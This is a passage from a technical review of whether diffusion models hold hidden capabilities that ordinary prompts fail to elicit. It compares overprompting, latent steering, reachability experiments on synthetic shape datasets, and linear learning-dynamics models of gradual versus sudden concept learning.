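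By contrast, Park and colleagues write that in their models the ability emerges suddenly "even at the level of latent representations", but it isn't clear that their measurements can show this. Barak and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues tracked quantities that could improve while accuracy stayed flat. Park and colleagues changed the embedding and then counted correct images, which still measures accuracy. Their result shows that the abrupt improvement also occurs under intervention, and earlier than under the ordinary prompt. Testing whether the representations themselves change abruptly would require a measure like the one for modular addition. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The circle experiments don't identify a comparable mechanism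 for combining size and colour.

### Competence and performance

Park and colleagues connect their view to Noam Chomsky's distinction, made in the 1960s, between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. A fluent speaker who is tired or distracted makes mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Park and colleagues give the example of a bilingual person who usually speaks one language and uses the other only when the situation calls for it. They compare this to language models that did badly on a large set of tests until researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning.

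Psychologists who study children face a similar problem, because a child may fail a test by misunderstanding the instructions. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for this effect in language models. Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, or by checking which one it assigns the higher probability. Asking is more demanding because it tests comprehension of the question as well as grammar. Across four kinds of task, Hu and Frank found that more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. This fits the diffusion experiments, where the gap also appears in networks partway through training.

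The distinction helps only if one can say which failures to disregard. In an extreme case from *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, someone whose view is blocked can't read the page but hasn't lost the ability to read. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and they argue that one shouldn't infer a lack of competence from a failure with some other cause. They count grokking as an example of such a failure, because memorized answers interfere with a method the network already has. They call a demand auxiliary when it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested.

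The small blue circle is a less obvious case. If the ability is combining colour and size in a picture, then reading the conditioning vector is a separate step, and the successful embedding swaps suggest that the network can learn the two at different times. But the model was trained to draw pictures that match conditioning vectors. If the ability is drawing what the vector specifies, then failing on the ordinary vector is a failure of competence, and a U-Net that could draw the circle from a better embedding has only part of what the task requires.

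## The view that access depends on captions, data and where one intervenes

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues treat reachability as a property of a model together with a method of control, so they don't need to choose between these descriptions. The same network can score close to 0 for a picture under naive prompting and above 0.5 under steering, and by their definition both figures are correct. Park and colleagues describe the gap as a stage of training that some networks never get past. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues find gaps in networks that have finished training and attribute them to the training images, the captions and where one intervenes.

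Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, draw a similar distinction between what a model can produce and what its users can get it to produce. They test this by sampling an output from a model and asking people to reproduce it using the model. Since the model has already made the picture, a poor copy suggests a problem with the controls. Text-to-image models did badly, and an alternative steering mechanism more than doubled their score. Failures on unseen combinations are harder to interpret, because no earlier sample shows that the model can draw them.

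### Two overlapping shapes

Each training image in the reachability study shows two shapes on a black background, one partly covering the other. Each shape is a circle, triangle or square in red, green or blue, and the two shapes always differ in colour. Nine pairs of shapes and six ordered pairs of colours make 54 combinations. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues drew 1,000 images of each, 64 pixels square, with captions in a fixed form such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The four concepts are back colour, back shape, front colour and front shape.

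The U-Net has only 3.7 million weights and receives captions through T5-Small, a pretrained language model. In the circle experiments, the network that embeds the request learned alongside the rest of the U-Net, so it could lag behind. Here the text encoder's weights stay fixed, so if a caption fails, the U-Net hasn't learned to use that caption's embedding properly.

For each version of the dataset, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained four networks from different random seeds for 70 passes through the data. They then sampled 100 images with each method of control and used classifiers to check all four concepts. On 5,400 images that people had labelled, the classifiers were right 96.6 per cent of the time.

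### Fitting a steering vector

To fit a steering vector $v$ for the embedding $\mathcal{E}(y)$ of a starting caption $y$, one keeps the weights $\theta$ frozen and minimises the usual error on images $x_0$ of the target combination:

$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\bigl(x_t,\, t,\, \mathcal{E}(y) + v\bigr) \right\|^2$$

The vector starts at zero and is adjusted 5,000 times. To steer at the bottleneck, one adds $v$ to the bottleneck's output instead. In both cases, the finished vector is the same for every image and every denoising step.

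The fitted vector for the embedding has 5,120 numbers (512 for each of ten pieces of text), and the one for the bottleneck has 8,192. Park and colleagues had only two strengths to set, because they took their directions for "blue" and "large" from the model's own embeddings. A fitted vector is more powerful and needs pictures of the target, so it may supply part of the ability it seems to reveal.

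On the balanced dataset, naive prompting and steering through the embedding both reached the target more than 90 per cent of the time. The accuracy of steering at the bottleneck depended heavily on the starting caption. When that caption was "a green triangle behind a red triangle", accuracy fell as the target differed from it in more concepts. Targets that were reached less often also tended to need larger steering vectors.

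Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that where one intervenes "critically impacts reachability". Someone who tried only the bottleneck, starting from a badly chosen caption, might have concluded that the network couldn't draw combinations that it drew easily from an ordinary prompt. So a network may still have an ability even when an intervention fails to produce it. In most later experiments, the researchers started from a caption that already described the target and used the vector to correct the network's response to it.

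### How many partners a value has

Leaving a combination out of training doesn't by itself create a gap between prompting and intervention. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed one of the 54 combinations, the networks could still generate it. They tried this with three combinations, and naive prompting did best, with embedding steering close behind.

The small blue circle was a much harder case, probably because the rest of the training set showed so little about it. "Small" appeared with only one colour, and "blue" with only one size. By contrast, removing one combination with a green shape at the back from the 54-combination dataset leaves 17 others, so the network still has plenty of evidence that back colour varies independently of everything else.

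Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*. They trained diffusion models, each on about 15,000 images of single coloured shapes, and varied the number of colours in which each shape appeared. When a shape appeared in two colours on average, accuracy on the colour-shape combinations missing from the training set was near 40 per cent. With four colours it was between 59 and 100 per cent, and with six or more it was always 100 per cent. In a related experiment, adding more images of combinations already in the training set did not consistently improve accuracy.

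Sethi and colleagues conditioned their models in the ordinary way and didn't try steering. Their results therefore show only when ordinary conditioning works, and the models with two colours per shape may still have had a hidden capability.

### When a value becomes rare

In the next experiment, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues chose a red triangle behind a green square as the target and gradually removed images with a red shape at the back. They added images of other combinations to keep the total near 54,000. Images with a red shape at the back started as a third of the total. The networks' accuracy fell only slightly until that share reached about 1 per cent, then dropped quickly. It dropped less under steering than under prompting. The results were similar for the other three concepts and in a smaller test on photographs of faces.

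One per cent of this dataset is 540 images, and 18 of the 54 combinations have a red shape at the back. If the cuts were even, the network still saw about 30 images of each, with every front colour and shape that can go with red. The number of distinct combinations, the measure that mattered most to Sethi and colleagues, would then be unchanged. The 1 per cent threshold may therefore be too low for a rare value that always appears alongside the same things, as many rare things do in real image collections.

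Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compare the sharp drop to a phase transition, a term Park and colleagues also use, but the two groups measured different things. Each point on the reachability curve comes from networks trained on a different dataset and tested after training, so the threshold is an amount of data. In the circle experiments, the dataset stays the same and the transition happens at some point during training.

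The two could still be related. A faint colour affects the loss only slightly in each image, and it delays learning. A rare value affects the loss in only a few images, so it might delay learning too. If it does, a network below the 1 per cent threshold might need more than 70 passes through the data, and the threshold would move as training went on. Neither group varied the amount of data and the length of training together, so this remains unclear from their results.

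Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed every image with a square in front, leaving squares only at the back of the training images. This goes beyond an unseen combination, because the value "square" never appears in the role it has to fill. Every square in training was also partly covered, so to draw one in front, the network had to combine views that each lacked some part. Naive prompting failed, but steering through the embedding succeeded more than half the time in networks that had completed their training. For some targets of this kind, however, every method scored close to zero.

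### Concepts that always come together

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also imitated the biases of real image collections by building a dataset in which the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. This left 30 of the 54 combinations. The networks then had to draw images with blue non-circles or non-blue circles at the back.

This experiment is the closest of theirs to the small blue circle. Naive prompting couldn't reliably separate the two concepts, but steering, particularly through the embedding, did so with moderately high accuracy. So a gap between prompting and steering like the one Park and colleagues saw partway through training can also remain at the end. This fits the runs in which Park and colleagues' naive prompt never worked.

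Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues then added some images of blue triangles and squares at the back. Accuracy on such shapes rose quickly, past what looked like another threshold. Accuracy on circles of other colours also tended to rise, though less steadily, even without new examples of them. The researchers suggest that the network learns what a circle is partly by contrast, once "blue" no longer implies "circle". If so, separating two concepts might require examples of only one of them without the other.

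### Captions that leave things out

The captions in the earlier experiments named all four concepts. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues next restored the balanced images and removed information from the captions. To hide the back colour, for example, they shortened captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square" to "a triangle behind a green square" throughout the training set. They then tried to get the model to produce the full combination.

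When prompted with the full description, the networks usually got the concepts named in training captions right, but did little better than chance on the rest. Steering raised accuracy on the full combination but did not close the gap. For networks whose captions had named fewer than two of the four concepts, average accuracy fell below 0.30, though a network that always got the front shape right and guessed the rest would score far lower, about 0.06. Starting the steering from a full caption instead of a partial one made almost no difference.

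These failures differ from the earlier ones because all 54 combinations were still in the training images. A network that gives the back shape a random colour will quite often draw a red triangle behind a green square, so it can evidently produce the picture, but there is no reliable way to make it use a particular colour. The random noise at the start of generation determines the colour, and a fixed vector can't easily override it. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, the picture is producible but the model is hard to steer.

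Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues infer that captions help to organise the model's internal representations. This seems plausible, because when no caption mentions the back colour, nothing in the embedding varies with it, and so nothing in training would teach the U-Net to respond to an embedding that does. The bottleneck vector acts deeper inside the network and had much the same limitation. However, both kinds of vector stay the same across images and denoising steps, so a more flexible intervention might control the colour when these can't.

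### Masking the colour during training

Park and colleagues also studied missing captions, but during training. In their example, most pictured strawberries are red but few captions mention the color, and an existing text-to-image model drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. In the toy version, the model trained on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but not blue triangles. They masked the word "red" in the prompt for a chosen share of the red triangles.

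With no masking, the network learned to draw blue triangles. As the masked share rose, it took longer to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and the triangles shifted from blue through purple to red. At 100 per cent, a request for a blue triangle produced a red one, because no request for a triangle in training had named a colour and the network had learned to associate "triangle" with red.

They described the shift with an equation in which masking moves the target. If $z_1$ is colour (0 for red, 1 for blue), $z_2$ is shape (0 for circle, 1 for triangle) and $\alpha$ is the percentage masked, the outputs move downhill on

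$$L(z_1, z_2) = \bigl((1 - s\alpha) - z_1\bigr)^2 + (1 - z_2)^2$$

With the paper's value of $s = 0.01$, the outputs settle at $z_1 = 1 - \alpha/100$, where $\alpha$ is the masking percentage. At 50 per cent masking, $z_1$ settles at 0.5, halfway between red and blue, and further training does not change it.

The real runs at 50 per cent were less uniform. Under naive prompting, two of the five succeeded within 2,000 gradient steps and the other three had not. Under overprompting, all the runs reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 1,000 steps. So the networks that drew the wrong colour could already draw a blue triangle, but the ordinary request for blue was too weak to overcome the link between triangles and red. The equation can't represent this because it has no term for the strength of a request.

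Park and colleagues reported this comparison only at 50 per cent masking, where captions still named the colour for half of the red triangles. Testing whether overprompting also works at 100 per cent would be useful, because the caption experiments suggest that an ability gets harder to reach when a concept's labels are removed completely.

### Rounded-off and incomplete conditioning

In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) separated two ways a caption can lose information. It can give a value only approximately, as "red" does for an exact hue, or omit it. They trained a diffusion transformer (a diffusion model with a transformer in place of the U-Net) on objects that varied in shape, colour and size. Training covered four of the eight combinations. Of the other four, three differ from the nearest training combination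 in one concept, and one differs in two.

The model learned every combination when the conditioning gave exact values. Rounding each value to one of two options made unseen combinations less reliable. Keeping the exact values but dropping each one with a probability of 10 per cent typically made unseen combinations fail, and doing both gave the worst results. The model always received all three values at test time, so the damage came from training. The failures looked like concept memorization. For instance, a request for a large blue triangle produced a large red one.

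They then replaced the numbers with text, which they embedded with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They ran the same tests on MaskGIT, an image generator that isn't a diffusion model. The table gives the percentage of images with all the requested values.

| Model | Conditioning in training | Seen combinations | One concept away | Two concepts away |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diffusion transformer | Exact values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
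| Diffusion transformer | Text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| Diffusion transformer | Text with omissions | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT | Exact values | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| MaskGIT | Text | 84.1 | 52.0 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT | Text with omissions | 85.2 | 19.9 | 0.3 |

Changing to text lowered the diffusion transformer's accuracy even on combinations it had seen, so part of that loss is unrelated to recombining concepts. Omissions left accuracy on seen combinations roughly unchanged but reduced it on the hardest combination from 48.4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. A test that covered only familiar combinations would not have shown this drop.

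MaskGIT failed on the hardest combination even with exact values, so imprecise values don't explain the failure. It builds a picture by choosing pieces from a fixed list, and training penalizes a close choice as much as any other wrong one. Farid and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and found that the largest improvement came from having the model predict continuous values instead of list entries. The diffusion loss added comparatively little. They speculate that a continuous loss may make it easier to keep concepts separate inside the network.

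Some evidence supports this. MaskGIT did better on unseen combinations when it was also trained on a continuous objective, predicting some of its internal values from others. In the improved model, disabling the neurons associated with colour lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points on colour tests and by 5 on shape tests. In the standard model, the drops were 18 and 15 points, as one would expect if the same neurons served both concepts.

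In a side comparison, Farid and colleagues tested two ways of compressing the images that the diffusion transformer works on. Both led to similar final accuracy, but progress was gradual with one and more abrupt with the other. How suddenly a model learns may therefore depend partly on how it encodes images.

### Is the prompt the bottleneck?

The experiments with rare and tied concepts fit Park and colleagues' two-phase view fairly well. With the U-Net's weights frozen, some embedding makes it draw a square in front or a blue triangle at the back, but the caption's own embedding doesn't. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues describe this as a misalignment between the model's semantic and visual understanding. In their networks, however, more training didn't necessarily remove it, because the dataset provided little training signal to correct it.

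This account explains the effects of missing captions less well. If the prompt were the only obstacle, steering should have restored control over the concepts that the captions left out, but it mostly didn't. The network could draw every value of the missing concept, but it hadn't learned to set that concept separately in response to a signal. Farid and colleagues didn't try steering or overprompting in their conditioning experiments, so a model trained on text with omissions might have a hidden capability that a stronger request would bring out, or it might never have separated the concepts.

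Complete captions don't guarantee that a model can generate unseen combinations either. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) gave their models a separate code for every value. They paired concepts that had ten values each, such as colour and number of spheres, and held out a growing share of the 100 combinations from training. Accuracy on the unseen combinations fell as they held out more, even with 100,000 training images. In the most severe setting, each value appeared in training with only two values of the other concept, the level at which Sethi and colleagues also found low accuracy.

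With half the combinations held out, models that got a colour wrong tended to produce a similar one, and models that miscounted were usually off by one. Errors in placing one sphere at a given angle from another showed no clear pattern. A stronger request might plausibly correct the near misses, but it's harder to see what it would amplify in the angle errors. Jeong and colleagues also object that earlier studies of single objects used continuous inputs, such as exact colour values, which cover the range of combinations more densely than real captions do. The circle experiments used such inputs, and the results on rounding suggest that they made the task easier.

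Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues propose that companies could give users new controls instead of retraining models or collecting better data. This would help most where captions are complete but images are scarce or biased. Where captions regularly omit something, their results support writing better captions before training, because neither of their steering methods could compensate for the missing words.

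## The view that gradual learning explains the early success

Both of the views so far assume that the network can do more than an ordinary request brings out. A simpler possible explanation is that the network learns colour gradually. At some checkpoint, for example, a request for blue might move the circle only 30 per cent of the way from red to blue, so the classifier labels it red. A request twice as strong would move the circle 60 per cent of the way, and the classifier would label it blue. The overprompt would then succeed where the naive prompt fails, even though the network has only one half-learned response to colour.

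On this view, the interventions work early because they make up for a weak response, and the success looks sudden because the classifier sorts every circle into red or blue. Nobody seems to have published this argument about the circle experiment. The closest published dispute is over whether large language models gain abilities suddenly.

### How a cutoff can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the sudden gains reported as language models grew larger came from how the answers were scored. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right is about $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on whole answers rises from 0.03 to 0.59. When they counted the number of wrong digits, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.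 They also found that more than 92 per cent of a published list of sudden gains on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

One experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues is similar to the one with circles. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, and the average error in the rebuilt pictures fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild pictures abruptly. They state that language models may still have some abilities that really do appear suddenly.

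*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. A model has an underlying score $Z_s$ that varies from case to case, and the test reports only how often it exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

There $s$ is the model's size, but it could equally be the training step. For the circles, $Z_s$ would be how blue a circle is, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, and $\tau$ would be the classifier's boundary, say 0.5. If blueness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.05, the share of circles classified as blue goes from 2 to 98 per cent as the average blueness rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

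The classifier in the circle experiment probably has a narrow boundary like this, because Park and colleagues trained it on the widest ranges of red and blue that didn't overlap. A path plotted from its output could stay near red while the circles slowly turned purple, then swing towards blue. So the sharp corner in concept space may come partly from the classifier. Park and colleagues mark the stretch of each path between 25 and 75 per cent success, but the plot has no time axis, so the length of the stretch doesn't show how many steps it took.

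Requiring several properties to be right at once also makes a curve steeper. Okawa and colleagues had used this to explain why their networks suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. When they multiplied the classifier's probabilities for shape, size and colour, the score jumped late in training. When they added up progress on each property instead, it rose smoothly. They considered the smooth curve the misleading one, presumably because a picture with two of the three properties is still the wrong picture. In their toy model, the network has probability $p$ of learning each ability at each step, so the chance that it has all $n$ of them by step $t$ is

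$$P(n) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, the chance of having a given ability rises from 0.40 to 0.87 between steps 10 and 40, while the chance of having all three rises from 0.06 to 0.66. This probably matters less for the small blue circle, whose size is usually right long before its colour.

The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested language models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions at different points in training. In place of accuracy, it measured the probability the model gave to the right answer and, separately, the squared error of the model's predicted probabilities. Both measures still improved abruptly once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps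 in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some of the reported jumps but not others.

A smooth measure can also be a poor one. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), which shares authors with the circle experiment, gives the example of adding 10 and 11. Counting wrong digits treats 22 and 11 as equally bad answers, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

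This objection is weaker for the circles, because the average colour of the circle's pixels is continuous and measures exactly what was requested. Plotting it against training steps would show whether the circles turn blue slowly or all at once, but Park and colleagues didn't report it.

### A network that learns to copy its input

Testing whether gradual learning could also produce early success under overprompting requires a model of how the learning proceeds. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) provide one in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*. They use it to explain the order in which concepts appear and the shape of the paths, and they don't argue that it explains away hidden capabilities. Four of the five researchers behind the circle experiment also worked on this paper.

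When a diffusion model is given values for colour and size and works correctly, a classifier can read the same values from the image it generates. Yang and colleagues leave out the images and train a small network just to return its input, a task they call structured identity mapping. The training points form $s$ clusters, each on its own axis. The distance $\mu_p$ of cluster $p$ from the origin represents the concept signal, and the spread $\sigma_p$ represents how much the examples vary. The test point is the sum of the cluster centres. With two concepts and $\mu = (1, 2)$, the network trains on points around (1, 0) and (0, 2), then has to copy (1, 2). If the origin represents a large red circle, then (1, 0) is a large blue one, (0, 2) is a small red one and (1, 2) is a small blue one.

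The simplest version has one linear layer, which multiplies the input by a matrix. If the matrix starts near zero, the fraction of the requested value that the network outputs for concept $p$ is

$$r_p(t) = 1 - e^{-a_p t}, \qquad a_p = \sigma_p^2 + \frac{\mu_p^2}{s}$$

The rate $a_p$ is the average squared value of that concept in the training data, so the network learns a concept faster when its signal is stronger or its examples are more varied. The response starts to grow immediately and slows down as it approaches 1, so there is no single moment when the network gains the ability. Yang and colleagues also trained diffusion models on coloured circles, and the speed at which the outputs moved through concept space fell roughly exponentially, as the formula predicts.

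### Doubling the request

Yang and colleagues' formula can be applied to overprompting, though they don't do so themselves. With $s = 2$, $\mu = (1, 2)$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ for both concepts, the rate is $a_1 = 0.5025$ for the weak concept and $a_2 = 2.0025$ for the strong one. If a classifier detects a concept once the output passes half its proper value, then under a normal input it detects the strong concept at $t = 0.35$ and the weak one at $t = 1.38$.

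Now multiply the weak concept's input by $c$. The output grows by the same factor, so the network only needs a response of $1/(2c)$ to pass the halfway mark, and it reaches that at

$$t_c = -\frac{1}{a_1}\ln\left(1-\frac{1}{2c}\right)$$

Doubling the input brings the time forward from 1.38 to 0.57, and quadrupling it brings it forward to 0.27. (At 0.27 the strong concept isn't there yet, so the full combination would have to wait until 0.35.)

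This network had no hidden ability, yet an exaggerated prompt starts working in less than half the training time that a normal prompt needs. Early success under overprompting therefore doesn't by itself show that a model first gains an ability and later learns to connect prompts to it.

Comparing when overprompts of different strengths start to work is more informative. If the network learns gradually, a stronger overprompt should start to work earlier than a milder one, whereas if the ability appears suddenly, every overprompt strong enough to use it should start to work at the same step. We can't tell which happens from Park and colleagues' main figure, because it shows only the best of the five colour values at each checkpoint. Plotting the five curves separately would be an easy way to find out.

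The latent intervention also doesn't settle whether the network learned colour suddenly or slowly, even though it starts to work at about the same step as overprompting. It does much the same thing as overprompting, and it uses the same extreme blue as the strongest overprompt. Adding $\alpha$ times the blue part of the embedding makes that part $1+\alpha$ times as large, which in a linear network is equivalent to multiplying the colour request by $1+\alpha$. Two methods that amplify the same response would start to work at similar times however quickly the network learned colour. A steering vector fitted to pictures of the target, like those of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, would test the timing more independently because it doesn't need the extreme colour.

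### Why nothing works before the turn

The one-layer model can't explain why no method worked before about 6,000 steps. To compare the model with the experiment, we can score each colour request by its blue value minus its red value. An average red circle in training scores −0.2 and the ordinary blue request scores 0.2, a distance of 0.4. The strongest overprompt scores 0.9, which is 2.75 times as far from red. If the ordinary prompt starts to work at 8,000 steps, as in the successful runs, then by the formula the strongest overprompt should start to work at about 2,300.

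Yang and colleagues point out a related weakness of the one-layer model. It learns each concept independently, so its path can't make the detours they see in deeper networks, where the output sometimes heads for the test point, turns back towards a training cluster and then returns. They therefore analyse a network with two linear layers that share their weights. If one leaves out the interaction between concepts, its response $w$ to a concept with rate $a$ follows

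$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2a\,w\,(1-w)$$

This gives an S-shaped curve. The response grows in proportion to its current size, so a network that starts near zero has almost no response for a long time, and multiplying the request during that time has almost no effect. The table applies both formulas to the five colour values in the circle experiment, assuming that the ordinary prompt starts to work at 8,000 steps and that the two-layer response starts at 0.001.

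| Blue value in the request | Distance from red, relative to the ordinary request | Predicted start, one layer (steps) | Predicted start, two layers (steps) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.65 | 1.25 | 5,900 | 7,500 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 3,900 | 6,900 |
| 0.85 | 2.25 | 2,900 | 6,500 |
| 0.95 | 2.75 | 2,300 | 6,300 |

The last figure is close to the 6,000 steps that Park and colleagues found, but the match isn't evidence for the gradual view, because it depends on the starting value. If that value were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the strongest overprompt would work from about 5,400 steps. The table does show that smooth learning can include a long period when every request fails, followed by one when only exaggerated requests succeed.

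It also shows that the timing test needs closely spaced checkpoints, since the two-layer predictions differ by only a few hundred steps. The two-phase view also allows the five curves to rise at different times, because if the connection between prompt and ability improves slowly after the turn, a mild overprompt could start to work later than a strong one. The views differ most clearly for very strong requests. On the S-shaped curve, each further doubling of the request brings the start forward by about another 800 steps, whereas if the ability appears suddenly, no request can work before that point. Raising $\alpha$ in the latent intervention would be one way to look for this limit, at least until the embedding becomes so extreme that the pictures break down.

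Park and colleagues' other evidence for a sudden ability is that the interventions reach 50 per cent success right at the turn in concept space. But if the outputs linger near the small red corner before turning, checkpoints from the whole pause would sit at almost the same place on the plot. An intervention that began to work at any time during the pause would then appear to start working at the turn.

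The two-layer model has a counterpart to the successful embedding swaps. Replacing one of its layers with the finished version raises the response from $w$ to roughly $\sqrt{w}$, so the hybrid passes the halfway mark when $w$ reaches 0.25, which is also when a doubled request starts to work.

"Gradual" and "sudden" learning are fairly similar here. The S-shaped curve is smooth but rises fairly quickly after a long flat start, and Yang and colleagues themselves describe the stages of learning in their two-layer network as phase transitions. The remaining disagreement is whether the network has one thing to learn about colour or two. In the linear models there is only one, and every kind of request depends on it.

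### Guidance, nonlinearity and runs that never respond

Classifier-free guidance didn't help before the turn either. On the S-shaped curve, it has very little to amplify for most of that time, but shortly before the ordinary prompt starts to work, it should act somewhat like overprompting. The comparison isn't exact, because guidance also strengthens the request for a small circle, and every small circle in training was red.

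A real denoiser isn't linear either, so doubling the number for blue needn't double its effect. Generation also takes a hundred steps or more, each starting from the result of the last. A slight lean towards red or blue while the image is still mostly noise might decide the final colour. If so, a smooth change in the weights could cause an abrupt change in the finished pictures, and even the average pixel colour would jump. To look for gradual learning behind such a jump, one could give the network the same noisy image with different requested colours and measure how much its noise estimate changes. This would work at every checkpoint without generating pictures.

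Separate evidence indicates that diffusion models learn some kinds of structure in stages. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) describes models that learned the rules of an artificial grammar level by level. It also predicts that, with limited data, samples stay coherent over longer stretches as training continues.

The differences between runs are hardest for the gradual view to explain. In both linear models, a network that learns colour slowly is slow to respond to every kind of request, so the naive prompt and the overprompt should either both start working early or both start working late. In the circle experiment, the interventions started to work at about the same step in every run, but in some runs the naive prompt never worked. A network with a single response to colour could produce this only if that response reached about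 0.18 at the usual step, which is enough for the strongest overprompt, and then stayed below 0.5 for the remaining 14,000 steps.

Yang and colleagues describe how learning can fail permanently in the two-layer model when interaction with another concept pushes a response to zero before it can grow. Overprompting would fail in those runs too, because multiplying a request has no effect on a response of zero. The gradual view needs some other reason for the response to get stuck partway, such as a learned link between "small" and "red" that a weak request for blue never overcomes. With that addition, the gradual view comes close to Park and colleagues' account, in which the network can already draw the circle but the ordinary prompt isn't enough to make it do so.

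## Does an intervention reveal an ability or supply it?

By about step 6,000, an intervention is enough to make the network in the circle experiment draw the small blue circle, but this doesn't show how much of the circle comes from the intervention. The less an intervention adds to the picture, the stronger the evidence that the network already had the ability. Overwriting the network's output with a finished picture of a small blue circle would work on any network, even one with random weights, so its success would not be evidence of an ability. A request for a slightly bluer blue contains almost none of the picture, so if it works, nearly all of the picture must have come from the weights.

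### What a network with random weights can do

This worry also applies to interventions that aren't absurd. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, took small transformers with random weights and trained only the parts that turn symbols into internal vectors and back. The layers in between, which do the computing, kept their random values. Networks with internal vectors of 1,024 numbers learned to add modulo 199 and to add ten-digit numbers, and they got every test answer right.

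If a model has every capability that some choice of input vectors can bring out, then the random network could already add before training. Zhong and Andreas accept a version of this conclusion, writing that some capabilities are present before training and need only a suitable encoding of the inputs. But for modular addition, training adjusted roughly 400,000 numbers and arranged the inputs in circles, as it does in networks where every layer is trained. It seems at least as natural to say that the embeddings learned a method that uses the random layers.

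New embeddings have limits. With vectors of 16 numbers, the random networks got only 1.3 per cent of the modular sums right. When the task was to memorize arbitrary facts, a random network scored 4.5 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent for a network of the same size with all its weights trained.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in research that tries to identify which algorithm a network uses. Researchers translate the network's internal state into the variables of a proposed algorithm, change one variable, translate back, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated. It also reports experiments in which language models with random weights perfectly matched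 an algorithm for choosing the right name in a sentence.

They also found that the longer a model had trained, the simpler the translation could be. So the amount of help a network needs can be informative, even though a yes-or-no test is worthless when the help is unlimited.

### What each method adds

Park and colleagues' latent intervention uses only the model's own embeddings and no picture of the target, but they had to know which way to push and how hard. Picking one of 16 settings conveys at most 4 bits of information, and picking one of the five overprompts at most 2.3. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) These figures exclude the knowledge used to make the lists of options. Picking from a list with one entry conveys no information, even if that entry is a complete solution.

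A fitted steering vector can hold much more information than is needed to specify the desired output. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted 5,120 numbers to steer through the embedding, although specifying one of the 54 combinations takes less than 6 bits. But the same vector is used for every image, so it can't store a separate picture for each starting noise, and it can affect the image only through the frozen network.

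Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) take a direction from one language model and add it to another. To find the direction, they subtract the first model's internal activations from those of a version with further training. They then translate the difference into the second model's internal space and add it there. A direction from a 4-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics exam questions from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent. Nobody trained the larger model for this, but the direction comes from training the smaller one.

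Another method needs a single picture of the target. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, add noise to the picture at several levels. From each noisy version, they move to a nearby image that is especially probable under the model, which they call a concept prototype. They select a few prototypes that together account for the original picture and merge them, giving each one more weight in the parts of the picture it fits best. They use the result to steer generation through classifier-free guidance.

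They tested this on handwritten digits in 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour, 40 of which they left out of training. A starting picture already shows the combination to be generated, so they compared the generated images with other pictures of the same combination as well as with the starting pictures. Their score combines how realistic the generated images are with how much of the variety in the real ones they cover. Against the other pictures, the method scored 63.0 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for using the most similar class from training and 0.0 per cent for adding random variation to the starting picture.

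On photographs of faces, random variation around the starting picture scored 64.0 per cent against the starting pictures and 20.2 against others, as one would expect from copying. Wang and colleagues' method scored 20.3 and 15.6. Its images were more realistic than the near-copies but covered less of the variety. Training a small add-on to the model with the generated images raised the score against other pictures to 24.7.

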